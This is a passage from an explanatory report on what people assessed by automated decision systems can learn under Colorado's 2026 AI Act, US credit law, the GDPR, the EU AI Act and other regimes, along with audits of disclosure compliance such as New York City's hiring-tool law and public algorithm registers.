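A match shows that the words were in the training data, but not that the model wrote them because of that document. Thousands of documents may contain the same phrase, and the model may have learned the fact from a document that worded it differently. The search can also miss the real source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code after renaming items such as variables, and each new name interrupted the matching text. For passages longer than 15 tokens, the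 tool scored about 30 to 45 percentage points below a competing method on a measure of how high the true source ranked in the results.

If a language model recommended refusing a loan because of "insufficient income", OLMoTrace might find that phrase in thousands of web pages. None of them would explain the refusal, and the applicant could not dispute it by showing that one of the pages was wrong. A datasheet that gave the number of past borrowers with incomes like hers would help her more, because if there were only a few, she would have grounds to ask a person to review her case.

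## What the law requires people to be told

Developers can document a model thoroughly without showing the documents to the people it assesses. What those people learn depends mostly on the law where they live, and often on whether they ask. Many laws entitle people to know that a computer system was used in a decision, or why the decision went against them. A Colorado law that takes effect on 1 January 2027 is unusual because it also lets them ask for the system's version number.

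### Colorado's notices

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers decisions about education, jobs, housing, loans, insurance, health care and public benefits. It replaces a broader 2024 law that Colorado never implemented. The Act applies to software that processes personal data and produces an output, such as a score, ranking or recommendation, to guide a decision about an individual. Both simple scoring formulas and neural networks can qualify. The output must "materially influence" the decision, meaning it affects the outcome and is more than a minimal factor.

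Before a decision, deployers must give people clear notice that they use an AI system. A prominent link or sign near the place where people apply is enough. If the decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to send them a plain-language description of the decision and the system's part in it. This applies to refusals, and to prices or terms so much worse than other people's that they are likely to limit the person's access.

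The adverse outcome notice must explain how the affected person can request the system's name, which the notice itself does not have to give, along with its version number "if applicable", its developer, and the types, categories and sources of personal data it used. The notice must also explain the person's rights to correct false data and to ask a human to reconsider the decision.

Suppose Marta, the applicant with the outdated income figure, had applied for her loan in Denver in 2027. She would learn from the notice that the lender had refused her and that an automated score had contributed. If she asked for more, she would learn that Arden Analytics built the system, that version 3.2 produced her score, and that it used income data from Beacon Credit Bureau. To see the income figure itself, she would also have to request her personal data, because the first request covers only the types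 and sources of data.

Under the draft rules that Colorado published in August and October 2026, a deployer had 45 days to answer a request for personal data and another 45 to complete a human review. With the 30 days allowed for the notice, Marta could wait 120 days for a result even if she sent each request as soon as she could. The August draft would have required deployers to suspend an adverse outcome during a review "where possible". That would help a tenant whose landlord had declined to renew her lease, but not someone who had been refused a loan, because suspending the refusal would not give them the money.

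### What stays with the company

Colorado's Act gives the deployer more information than the applicant. A developer must tell the deployer the system's known limitations and describe, "to the extent known", the categories of data used to train it. Neither the developer nor the deployer has to pass the description of the training data on to the applicant. A woman with irregular income therefore has no right under the Act to find out whether the system was trained on data about people like her. The reviewer must have enough information to understand the system's intended use, its limitations, the categories of its inputs and the main factors behind the output, but the list doesn't include training data.

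The right to know the version also has a weak point in the record-keeping rules. Developers must keep version identifiers and records of changes for three years, but deployers must keep the records they need to show compliance, which "may include" version identifiers. A lender that does not store the version with each decision might give an applicant the current version number, which would mislead her if the system had changed since her refusal.

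The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* could have made this mistake more likely. It required deployers to show the system's details as soon as someone opened a link, without requiring proof of identity. Unless each link led to one person's record, the easiest way to comply would be a single web page describing the current system.

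Some hosted language models have no useful version number to report. The DeepSeek name, for example, stayed the same through ten releases. The Act partly addresses this by requiring developers to tell deployers about any update likely to have a material effect on the system's outputs, including changes to its parameters or default settings. But developers do not have to tell the people the system has already assessed.

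A deployer may also withhold trade secrets, provided it tells the applicant that it has withheld something. She knows the answer is incomplete, but the Act gives her no way to check whether the missing part is a trade secret. OQ was in a similar position when SCHUFA refused to disclose the elements of her score.

The Act does not require deployers to correct "opinions, predictions, scores, or protected evaluations". There is a reasonable case for this, since a prediction is not a fact that someone can correct with a payslip. The exclusion would not stop Marta from correcting her income, and under the August draft the lender would then have had to make the decision again with the right figure. The exclusion matters more when a company uses another company's score as an input. If a lender's system uses a credit score that reflects someone else's debt, the applicant cannot use the Act to correct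 the score. She has to dispute the debt with the credit bureau under federal law.

Many decisions fall outside the Act. It largely exempts hospitals, health insurers and other organisations subject to HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, although they must give patients a general notice that they use advanced technologies. It also excludes fraud prevention, so a person wrongly blocked by a fraud filter may not receive a notice. The Act lists "essential government services and public benefits" among the subjects it covers, but according to Mondaq (2026), the Department wrote in its October cover letter that the Act does not apply to state and local governments, and only encouraged them to comply. On that reading, a Colorado agency could run a system like Robodebt without having to give anyone the notice.

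### How the rules changed between August and November

The Act left much of the detail to the Attorney General, whose Department of Law filed draft rules on 11 August 2026. Their requirements for giving reasons went much further than the Act's. A deployer would have had to state the specific principal reasons for an adverse outcome, and citing "internal standards or policies" would not have been enough. The notice would also have had to include any score that was one of the reasons. In one of the draft's examples, a landlord charges a tenant a larger deposit because of her risk score of 82 out of 100, which is based on her rental history and credit score, and has to tell her all of this.

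Deployers would also have had to name every source of personal data, including the original source and any companies that passed the data on. This would help Marta, whose income figure went from a store card application to the bureau and then to the lender. If she knew the shop's name as well as the bureau's, she could probably work out that the figure dated from before she changed jobs, without having to ask the bureau where it came from.

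Under the August draft, a deployer would also have broken the rules if it could not explain how the system used a person's data, or could not accurately give the principal reasons for the result. Lenders using an opaque language model would have had to find a reliable way to explain the model's recommendations or stop using it for these decisions.

The Department received more than 60 comments and issued an interim draft on 6 October. Mondaq reports that this draft dropped the separate duty to state the principal reasons, although the phrase remained in several examples. The draft still required deployers to describe the system's role specifically and accurately, including the part played by any human reviewers. They also had to tell people whether the system had rejected them automatically or had worked from incomplete information. The deadline for answering a request about the system became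 15 days, whereas the August version had set ten business days for requests by post or email and immediate access online.

Dropping the requirement to give the principal reasons probably matters least for loans, because federal law already makes lenders give reasons for a refusal. Someone turned down for a job or a flat usually has no such right. Under the October draft, an employer could tell an unsuccessful applicant that an automated system's ranking made up half of its decision, but would have no separate duty to tell her why she ranked low.

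Businesses still thought the October draft required too much. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, asked for at least twelve months between publication of the final rules and the start of the duties. The Department had said only that it would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", and he objected that this statement would not bind it later. EPIC, a privacy organisation, joined two consumer and children's groups in urging stronger rules.

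The Department adopted the final rules on 19 November. According to the National Law Review (2026), they expressly cover loan servicing and debt collection, so the Act can apply to a borrower long after the original loan decision. Its summary lists duties to disclose, correct data, offer human review and keep evidence. It does not mention principal reasons, so it is unclear whether the final rules restored the duty to give them, which disappeared in October.

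### When a human is involved

The duties in Colorado's Act apply when a score helps determine an outcome, even if a person makes the final decision. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026) stresses that there is no general exception for human review. Barnes & Thornburg's *Colorado’s New AI Hiring Law Creates Significant Compliance Considerations For Employers* (2026) gives the example of a manager who receives several hundred applications and mainly interviews the candidates an AI tool ranked highest. The rankings may count as a material influence even though the manager chose whom to hire.

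It is often hard to know how much an output influenced a decision-maker, so the drafts put the burden of proof on the deployer. Mondaq's *Colorado Releases Proposed Rules For Its AI And Chatbot Safety Laws* (2026) explains that the August draft offered two possible definitions of influence. Both presumed that a person's score materially influenced a decision if the decision-maker saw the score and the decision was consistent with it, unless the deployer could show otherwise. The October draft listed evidence that a deployer could use, such as a decision-maker's independent analysis of the underlying documents.

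This is a sensible rule, because an officer's agreement with a score is weak evidence that the officer checked it. The deployer can find out more easily than an outsider, and the presumption gives it a reason to record how its officers reach decisions. The presumption could also lead officers to write justifications for decisions they had already made.

Colorado's definition of meaningful human review includes the usual conditions of authority, information, training and not defaulting to the output, and also requires the reviewer to consider the relevant primary evidence. The August draft added that, where feasible, the reviewer should not be the person who made the original decision or someone who reports to them. The reviewer could not use another automated decision system to help with the review. The deployer would have to record when the review happened, what evidence the reviewer had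 and why they reached their conclusion. Officer 27's review would clearly fail this standard, because the officer confirmed Marta's refusal within a minute without opening her credit file.

Some of the draft's examples set a lower standard. In one, a shop refuses a customer a store credit card. The reviewer checks that the system worked properly, sees that the customer's credit score was below the minimum and confirms the refusal without looking at other evidence. That is hard to reconcile with the Act's requirement to consider primary evidence, and it would not reveal a false debt that had lowered the score. The draft also treated a full reversal as a sign that the review had been meaningful, although random reversals would meet that test and a careful review that upheld a correct decision would not.

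A person is entitled to this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The August draft listed factors for judging this, including the harm to the person, whether it was reversible, the cost of the review and the size of the company. The draft also included a presumption that a review was reasonable when someone had suffered a severe and irreversible denial of a basic need, such as housing. Under the adopted rules, a company that refuses a review as commercially unreasonable must support its decision with specific evidence.

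The list of factors partly corrects for reviewers' tendency to discount an applicant's loss, because the company has to count that loss as well as its own costs. But it does so only after the applicant asks for a review, and a small lender might still be able to show that reviewing a small loan costs too much.

### Who can enforce Colorado's Act

Only the Attorney General can enforce these duties, so an applicant who receives an incomplete notice cannot sue under the Act, though she keeps any rights she has under other laws. If the Attorney General thinks a company can fix a violation, he must give it 60 days to do so before taking action, unless the violation was knowing or repeated. The legislature gave the Department $46,190 for the financial year that ends in mid-2027, assuming the work would need 0.4 of a full-time post. The start date falls halfway through that year, but this is still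 very little money for a law that covers lending, housing and hiring across a state.

The AI company xAI is challenging the Act in federal court, which may also delay enforcement. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) explains that xAI has 28 days from the adoption of the rules to ask the court to block the Act, or until 17 December 2026 if the period runs from 19 November. Under a court order, the Attorney General cannot enforce the Act until 14 days after the court rules on that request. The Act still takes effect on 1 January 2027, so companies could owe people these notices for some time before anyone can penalise them for not sending them.

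### Reasons and data sources in US credit law

American lenders have had to explain refusals since the 1970s. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that turns down an applicant must either give her the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. The regulation that implements the Act does not allow the lender to say only that she failed to reach the minimum score. It makes no exception for complicated models, so a lender that cannot explain its model's output still may not give a vague reason.

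The Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires a lender that relied on a credit bureau's report to name the bureau. The applicant can then get a free copy of the report and dispute what is in it. If the lender used a credit score, it must also disclose the score, the main factors that lowered it and who supplied it.

Together, these laws would give Marta most of what she needs. The lender might state that her income was too low for the loan and name Beacon Credit Bureau. She could then order Beacon's report and find the old figure. She would not learn that the lender had used a model, let alone which version, because an officer working by hand could have sent her the same notice.

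The protection also has gaps. A credit bureau normally has 30 days to investigate a dispute, but even if it corrects the error, the lender does not have to reconsider the application. If the damaging information came from a company other than a credit bureau, the applicant can ask what kind of information it was, but the lender does not have to name the company.

Colorado lets lenders use their federal notice to comply with its Act too, if they add the information the Act requires. A loan applicant could then receive the reasons, the bureau's name, and instructions for finding out the system's version. This could be more useful than what either law requires alone.

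### The GDPR and two rulings on credit scores

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), anyone can ask a company for the personal data it holds about them and any available information about where the data came from. The company normally has a month to reply. The right applies whether or not the company used an algorithm. Marta would get the income figure and the name of the bureau, and she could have the figure corrected if it was wrong.

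The right to an explanation is narrower, applying only when a decision is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. Companies must tell people that such decision-making exists and provide "meaningful information about the logic involved", which people can also request. In most of these cases, a person can also demand that a human intervene and can contest the decision.

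The word "solely" left a gap in cases like OQ's, where one company calculates the score and another makes the decision. The 2023 SCHUFA ruling narrowed that gap by placing the duty to explain on the credit bureau when a lender draws strongly on its score. It is still somewhat unclear how strongly a lender must draw on the score before this duty applies.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided in February 2025, the same court considered what the explanation has to contain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet suggested she might not pay. The court held that Dun & Bradstreet had to explain the procedure and principles it had actually applied to her data, in a form she could understand. It could not just send her a complicated formula, but it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed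 the result.

For Marta, that could mean being told that with an income of £2,100 she would have scored 0.48, enough for the loan. She could compare that income with the one the lender used and see that her real income should have got her the loan. The lender would not have to tell her the version number, but it would need to know which version had run, because it could hardly describe the procedure it had applied otherwise.

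The court also ruled that a company claiming an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interest against the individual's right to know. National law cannot simply exclude trade secrets from the right of access. This outside review is the clearest difference from Colorado, where the deployer decides what to withhold, subject to action by the Attorney General. European law also lets people complain to a regulator and go to court themselves, although, as OQ found, that can take years.

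Companies might try to avoid the duty to explain by adding a human to the process. Under guidelines from the European data protection authorities, a token review is not enough, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. But the applicant often cannot tell whether her case had a real review. If the company claims that it did, she may need a decision record like Marta's, which shows the times and the unopened file, to prove that she was entitled to an explanation.

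### The EU AI Act and its later start

The EU's AI Act covers systems that assist a human as well as those that decide alone. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness, select job applicants or determine access to public benefits. Three of its articles directly concern reviewers and affected people.

Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it, and remain aware of automation bias, which the article names. Experiments on warnings suggest that awareness helps somewhat but does not solve the problem. A separate provision requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

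Article 26(11) requires deployers to tell people when a high-risk system makes or helps make decisions about them. Article 86 gives people the right to ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and they believe it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. Neither article requires the deployer to give them the system's version number or describe its training data. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right, so it mostly helps people who fall outside the GDPR's right to an explanation because a human was involved in the decision.

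These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but a few days before that date the EU postponed most of them with an amending law, the Digital Omnibus. For systems used in areas such as lending and employment, Articles 14 and 26 now apply from 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products, such as many medical devices, Article 14 applies from 2 August 2028.

It is less clear when people will be able to rely on Article 86. It is in a different chapter of the Act from the duties that the EU postponed. However, it applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that determine which systems are high-risk are in the postponed chapter. People will therefore probably find it hard to rely on Article 86 before December 2027.

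The AI Act generally applies to high-risk systems already on the market before the start date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A lender that keeps an old scoring system unchanged might not owe its applicants these notices, while a competitor with a redesigned one would. People could dispute whether a change was significant, and a record of the system's versions would then be evidence of whether the law applied.

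### California, Connecticut, Britain and Australia

California's rules on automated decisions take effect on the same day as Colorado's Act. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) notes in *A view from DC* that their thresholds differ greatly, and that many systems may fall outside California's rules because the underlying privacy law covers only certain businesses. Covered companies must tell people before using an automated system for a significant decision, and must explain on request how the system reached its result. In many cases people can opt out, but a company need not offer this if it lets them appeal to a qualified human reviewer.

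California's rules differ from Colorado's mainly in how they treat human involvement. They apply only when software replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. If a reviewer understands the output, considers it along with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision, the company does not have to send the notice. A Californian applicant may therefore learn nothing about the system because a person was supposed to check it, even if that person usually follows the score.

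Barnes & Thornburg also list Connecticut among the states with measures on automated employment decisions. Employers' duties to notify job applicants there begin in 2027 and are narrower than Colorado's, which also cover loans and housing.

Britain relaxed its version of the GDPR in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Companies now have more freedom to make significant decisions about people without a human, unless they use especially sensitive data such as health records. But they must give people information about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and get a human to intervene. These safeguards apply only if there was no "meaningful human involvement" in the decision. Marta's lender might argue that officer 27's confirmation was meaningful involvement, so it didn't owe her the safeguards. Her decision record would be good evidence against that argument, but she may not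 know the record exists.

Australia's duty, which begins on 10 December 2026, is more general. Organisations must explain in their privacy policies what kinds of personal information their computer programs use and what kinds of significant decisions the programs make or substantially help to make. They do not have to tell a person when a program has contributed to a decision about her. Someone refused a loan could learn from the policy that the lender uses software for such decisions, but not whether it did so in her case.

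### What each law provides

The table shows what an affected person can learn and whether she has to ask for it. "Automatically" means the organisation must provide the information without being asked.

| Law | AI use | Developer | Version | Training data | Input data | Reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado's Act | Automatically | On request | On request, if there is a number | No | On request | System's role automatically; duty to give principal reasons dropped in October draft |
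| US credit law | No | Supplier of any credit score, automatically | No | No | Credit bureau's name automatically; its report on request | Automatically or on request, as the lender chooses |
| GDPR | Automatically, if solely automated | No | No | No | On request | On request, if solely automated |
| EU AI Act | Automatically, from December 2027 | No | No | No | No, but the GDPR applies | On request |
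| California's rules | Automatically, before use | No | No | No | Categories automatically; own data on request | On request |
| UK data protection law | Automatically, if no meaningful human involvement | No | No | No | On request | On request, if no meaningful human involvement |
| Australia's privacy law | In the privacy policy only | No | No | No | Kinds of data in the policy; own data on request | No |

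None of these laws gives a person the right to a description of the data used to train the system that assessed her. The EU AI Act does require developers of general-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots, to publish a summary of the content used to train them. A loan applicant assessed with one of these models could read its summary if she knew which model the lender had used. She would learn broadly what kinds of text the model was trained on, but not whether a lender had ever tested it on people with incomes like hers.

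## What audits find when they look for these disclosures

Researchers usually find few of the disclosures that laws and policies call for. When one is missing, they often cannot tell whether the organisation has broken the rules, has no system to disclose, or is exempt.

### New York City's hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, has attracted more of these studies than most such laws. It covers software that scores, ranks or screens people for jobs and promotions. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection explains in *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* that employers may use such a tool only if it has had a bias audit within the past year, and that they must publish information about the audit and notify candidates. The audit compares how the tool treats people of different sexes and races, so it would not show an applicant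 why the tool ranked her low.

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) tested whether job seekers could find these documents. In October and November 2023, 155 students searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer.

| Employers | Number | Published an audit | Published a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 (5%) | 12 (4%) |
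| Not advertising jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 (3%) | 1 (1%) |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

Only 11 employers had published both an audit and a notice. The students could not see notices that employers send after someone applies, so the study probably undercounts those. It may overstate how common published audits are, because the researchers sampled from a list that included employers whose audits they had already found. The rest of the list was mostly companies that hire Cornell University graduates, and other employers may behave differently.

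Students often ran out of time after clicking through an average of 17 pages for a notice and 19 for an audit. The audits they found were mostly tables with little explanation. Only three notices mentioned the types of data the tool used.

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) searched for much longer in *Auditing the Audits*. After hundreds of hours, they had found 44 reports covering 116 audits by November 2024. The reports covered about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, the largest in the United States by revenue. An industry report found that more than 98% of these companies use software to manage job applications, but the law may not cover some of that software.

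The city had no central collection of audits, and employers or auditors often posted a new audit at the same web address as the old one. Someone rejected in 2023 might find only the 2024 audit, with no sign that an earlier one had existed. Gerchick and colleagues saved copies to prevent this, but one report disappeared before they had properly preserved it.

### What a missing audit can mean

The law lets employers decide whether it applies to them. Under the city's rules, a tool is covered if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Suppose one employer bases its decisions 40% on an AI score, 40% on an interview and 20% on references. A competitor uses the same software but counts the score for 50% and the interview for 30%. Only the competitor has to publish an audit, and applicants to either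 company have no way of knowing the weights.

Even the stated weights may understate the score's influence. An interviewer who has seen a low score may mark the candidate down, in which case the score affects both parts of the decision. The employer can still say in good faith that it gives the score no more weight than the interview.

Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where outsiders cannot tell whether a missing document is a violation. They list seven possible causes, which the table groups by what each would mean under the law.

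| Reason an applicant finds no disclosure | Has the employer broken the law? |
|---|---|
| It does not use a hiring tool | No |
| It uses a tool but has decided that the law does not cover it | No, if it has applied the rules correctly |
| It sends notices by email or post | Not by doing that, but it still has to publish the audit |
| It has posted the documents where few people would look | Possibly, since the audit results must be clear and conspicuous |
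| It does not know about the law, or is waiting for an auditor | Yes, if it is already using a covered tool |
| It has an audit of a covered tool but has chosen not to publish it | Yes |

The 18 published audits are therefore not enough to calculate the rate of compliance. The share of employers that complied by publishing an audit would be 100% if only those 18 used covered tools, but 9% if 200 did.

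The researchers and Consumer Reports, a consumer organisation, emailed the employers to ask whether they had missed anything. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Two supplied audits the students had missed, and one said it had stopped using the tools for jobs in New York. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) also reports that some employers avoided the tools because of the law. In those cases, a missing audit may be an effect of the law.

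Employers also have a reason to hide bad results. Each audit reports an "impact ratio":

impact ratio = selection rate for a group ÷ selection rate for the most-selected group

If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, but an employer that publishes a low ratio gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue. The fine for not publishing is at most $1,500 per violation per day, but a discrimination case could cost far more.

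Only nine of the 386 ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8. The tools may have been that fair, but auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market fall below that threshold and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer had removed an audit with low ratios from its website, though it may have stopped using the tool. Gerchick and colleagues add that many of the published ratios could fall below 0.8 depending on the sex and race of applicants for whom the audits lacked that data.

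### Enforcement that depends on complaints

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the city's enforcement of Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it ineffective. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of the test calls the auditors made to the city's hotline about hiring tools never reached the DCWP. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the hotline told one caller to take her complaint to the employer it was about.

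The DCWP had examined the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, in areas such as the auditors' independence and the quality of the data. This comparison doesn't cover employers that published no audit, but it suggests that a published audit may not meet the law's requirements even after the city has checked it.

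In its reply, the DCWP said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied mainly on complaints because its resources were limited. But a lack of complaints is poor evidence that employers comply. The worst violations may produce the fewest complaints, because an applicant who never received a notice has little reason to suspect that software ranked her.

The DCWP agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including better handling of complaints and closer checks of audits. It declined to study why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations that no one had complained about. Whether it can investigate proactively is unclear. Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gives it no power to do so, while the Comptroller concluded that it may but rarely does.

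The department has since become more active. *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026), a late-November note from the law firm WilmerHale, describes a larger budget, more staff and a new commissioner who has made algorithmic decisions an early priority. That may lead to more inspections of hiring tools, but the note also covers subscriptions, prices and fees, which will take up the same staff's time.

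### Public registers in Britain and the Netherlands

A public register avoids some of these problems by collecting disclosures in one place. Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) is a template that public bodies fill in to describe their algorithmic tools, and the government publishes the records on its website. It had published 125 records by early 2026, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site.

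According to the post, the government met its target of publishing records for all the relevant tools in its departments by the end of 2025. However, the target covered only tools that departments had identified by March 2025, and it excluded the public bodies attached to those departments, though many of these bodies must also publish records. A public body may therefore have used a tool to assess someone's case even if she can't find a record of it.

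The Dutch register is much larger. It had 109 entries when it opened in December 2022, according to Gemeente.nu, a news site for local government, and 675 at the start of 2025, according to a government letter to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament. The Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026) shows 1,450 entries and 513 participating organisations by 5 June 2026. Amsterdam had published 69 entries, Maastricht had joined but published none, and Gouda had not joined.

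Nobody has counted all the algorithms that Dutch public bodies use, so it is hard to judge how complete the register is. The Open State Foundation (2024), which campaigns for open government, said in December 2024 that the register covered 2% of the estimated number of algorithms with a significant effect on people. The register has roughly doubled in size since then, so it would now cover about 4% on the same estimate. The true share could be quite different, partly because one entry may describe several related algorithms.

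Individual agencies' counts are more reliable. According to a finance ministry letter reproduced on berthub.eu, the customs service had identified 48 significant algorithms and published them all. The tax administration had identified 84 and dealt with 39, which led to 35 entries. The ministry told the Tweede Kamer that its benefits agency would not finish publishing until 2026. That agency handles the childcare benefits at the centre of a scandal in which Dutch authorities wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, partly with the help of a risk-scoring model.

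Some omissions are deliberate. The finance ministry's plan has a category for algorithms that are exempt from publication. The health ministry told the Tweede Kamer that its inspectorate no longer needed to publish a risk model for nursing and care because it had stopped using the model. Leaving out retired models is reasonable if the register is meant to show what the government uses today, but it does not help someone trying to find out how an agency made a past decision.

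Registers also depend on agencies to report their own tools. In a second audit in New York, from August 2026, state auditors criticised the city for relying on its agencies in this way (City & State, 2026). The city replied that its latest annual report listed a record number of tools. A higher count does not show whether agencies have left out the tools most likely to cause complaints.

Australia requires most national government agencies to publish a statement about their use of AI. ADM+S's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026) reports that many agencies' statements were hard to find or uninformative a year after the requirement began. A project described in ANU Cybernetics' *About this tracker* saves and compares successive copies of the statements, so readers can see what an agency has changed. It also shows which agencies have published a statement,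 which have not yet done so and which are exempt, although the researchers call this their best reading of each agency's duties.

### Whether an entry identifies the version used

The British and Dutch registers both show version numbers that a reader could mistake for the version of the algorithm. In the British register, *Algorithmic transparency records*, the listing has an "ATRS version" field, which gives the version of the template. The Dutch Algorithm Register shows "Publication Standard 1.0" next to an algorithm, along with the date of the entry's last change.

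A full entry may describe the model in more detail, and the British template has a technical section for this. But even an entry that gives the exact model version doesn't record which version was used for a particular decision. Suppose a council uses a model to assess a woman's housing application in March, updates the model in May and then updates its register entry. If she checks the entry in June, she will find the new version. To learn which version the council used for her application, she would need either its record of the decision or an entry listing every version and the dates it was in use.

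She might still learn from the entry that the council uses a model, who supplied it and whom to ask. With the date of her decision, she could then request the model version and the data about her.

### How often developers describe their training data

Public bodies and lenders can pass on only what developers tell them. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other companies build products. It used 100 yes-or-no indicators, 20 of them about training data. Seven developers reported on their own practices, and the researchers gathered the information for the other six.

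The average score was about 41 out of 100. IBM scored highest with 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about.

The average was 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024. It has fallen since then, partly because the researchers replaced many of the indicators in 2025 and added companies they had not scored before. Some companies also disclosed less. In 2024, AI21 Labs, one of the highest scorers, published the computing power and energy it used to train its model, but it did not do so in 2025.

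The index also covers whether a developer publishes a change log and a policy for naming and retiring versions. These would help a lender record which model it used. The indicators on training data cover its sources, size, languages and subject areas.

Model cards, documents that describe a model's uses and limits, are also uneven. In 2024, Weixin Liang and colleagues analysed 32,111 of them on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Developers filled in the training section most consistently and the sections on limitations, evaluation and environmental impact least. A completed section may still contain little information. For example, a developer could name a dataset and list a few settings in the training section without disclosing whose records the dataset contains.

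The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical devices and publishes a summary for most of those it authorises. *Evaluating transparency in AI/ML model characteristics for FDA-reviewed medical devices* (2025) scored the summaries of 1,012 AI devices on 17 points, such as the source and size of the datasets and the accuracy of the device. The average score was 3.3 out of 17, and more than nine in ten summaries did not state where the training data came from.

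An earlier review of 692 devices by Muralidharan and colleagues (2024) found that only 3.6% of the summaries reported the race or ethnicity of the people in the studies. Patients can therefore rarely learn from these documents whether anyone tested a device on people of their own race or ethnicity. These reviews cover only public documents, and the FDA may know more because manufacturers also submit confidential material.

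### When people ask about their own case

If a register or model card doesn't answer a person's question, people in Europe can ask the organisation directly. *The Unaccountable State of Surveillance* (2017) reports on 184 requests for personal data that Norris and colleagues sent to organisations in ten European countries before the GDPR took effect. In 71% of cases, the organisation either did not address automated decisions or did not address them as the law required. Some of these organisations may have made no automated decisions, but the person asking could not tell that from a reply that didn't mention them.

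In a later test of the GDPR by Dexe and colleagues (2022), volunteers asked 26 insurance companies in Denmark, Finland, the Netherlands, Poland and Sweden how they had set the volunteers' premiums. The replies varied and were often incomplete. The researchers suggest that differences between translations of the GDPR may be partly responsible, because they can lead companies to understand the duty differently. The companies also had some room to dispute whether the duty applied, since it depends on whether a decision was fully automated.

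Uber closed some drivers' accounts after its systems flagged possible fraud, and in 2020 the drivers went to court in Amsterdam to find out why. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, and in 2021 a lower court accepted this. The drivers appealed, and in April 2023 the appeal court ruled that Uber had not shown that the human involvement was much more than symbolic, and ordered it to explain the decisions.

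The drivers waited nearly two and a half years for an order entitling them to an explanation. In October 2023, a court found that Uber had still not given two of them enough information and held it liable for €584,000 in penalties. A union and an organisation that specialises in workers' data rights supported the drivers. Without such support, someone refused a small loan would probably have given up much sooner.

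Nobody can yet measure how well companies answer requests for a model's version under Colorado's Act, because the right to that information begins in January 2027. A useful study would send requests about decisions made before and after a known update, and check whether companies gave the version used for each decision or just the current one.

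## Experiments on what disclosure does for the people affected

A full explanation of a decision can help the affected person look for a mistake, but it may only make her feel better about the result. Experiments on affected people mostly measure how fair or trustworthy a decision seems to them. These measures do not show whether disclosure helped anyone tell a wrong decision from a right one.

### Fewer appeals against an imagined ruling

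Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. Some participants read how the AI worked (a process explanation), others read how it had reached its recommendation (an outcome explanation), and the rest read no explanation. The results below come from a UCD Smurfit School press release, *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*.

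| Average on a seven-point scale | No explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive trust (confidence that the process is reliable) | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| Affective trust (emotional confidence in the process) | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 (process) or 4.33 (outcome) |

Even with an explanation, the average intention to appeal stayed above the middle of the scale. Participants were only imagining the case, whereas a real litigant has to think about fees and deadlines and may have a home or a job at stake. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026), a review of evaluations in Britain, found no study of the effects on people whose own cases had gone through an AI-assisted process in the justice system.

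UCD Smurfit School presents the results as showing how to strengthen trust in AI-assisted rulings and make them seem more legitimate. The value of the drop in appeals depends on whether the rulings were right. The press release does not mention a version of the scenario in which the AI made a mistake participants could notice. Unless the researchers varied whether the AI made such a mistake, their results cannot show whether the explanations discouraged justified appeals, unjustified ones or both.

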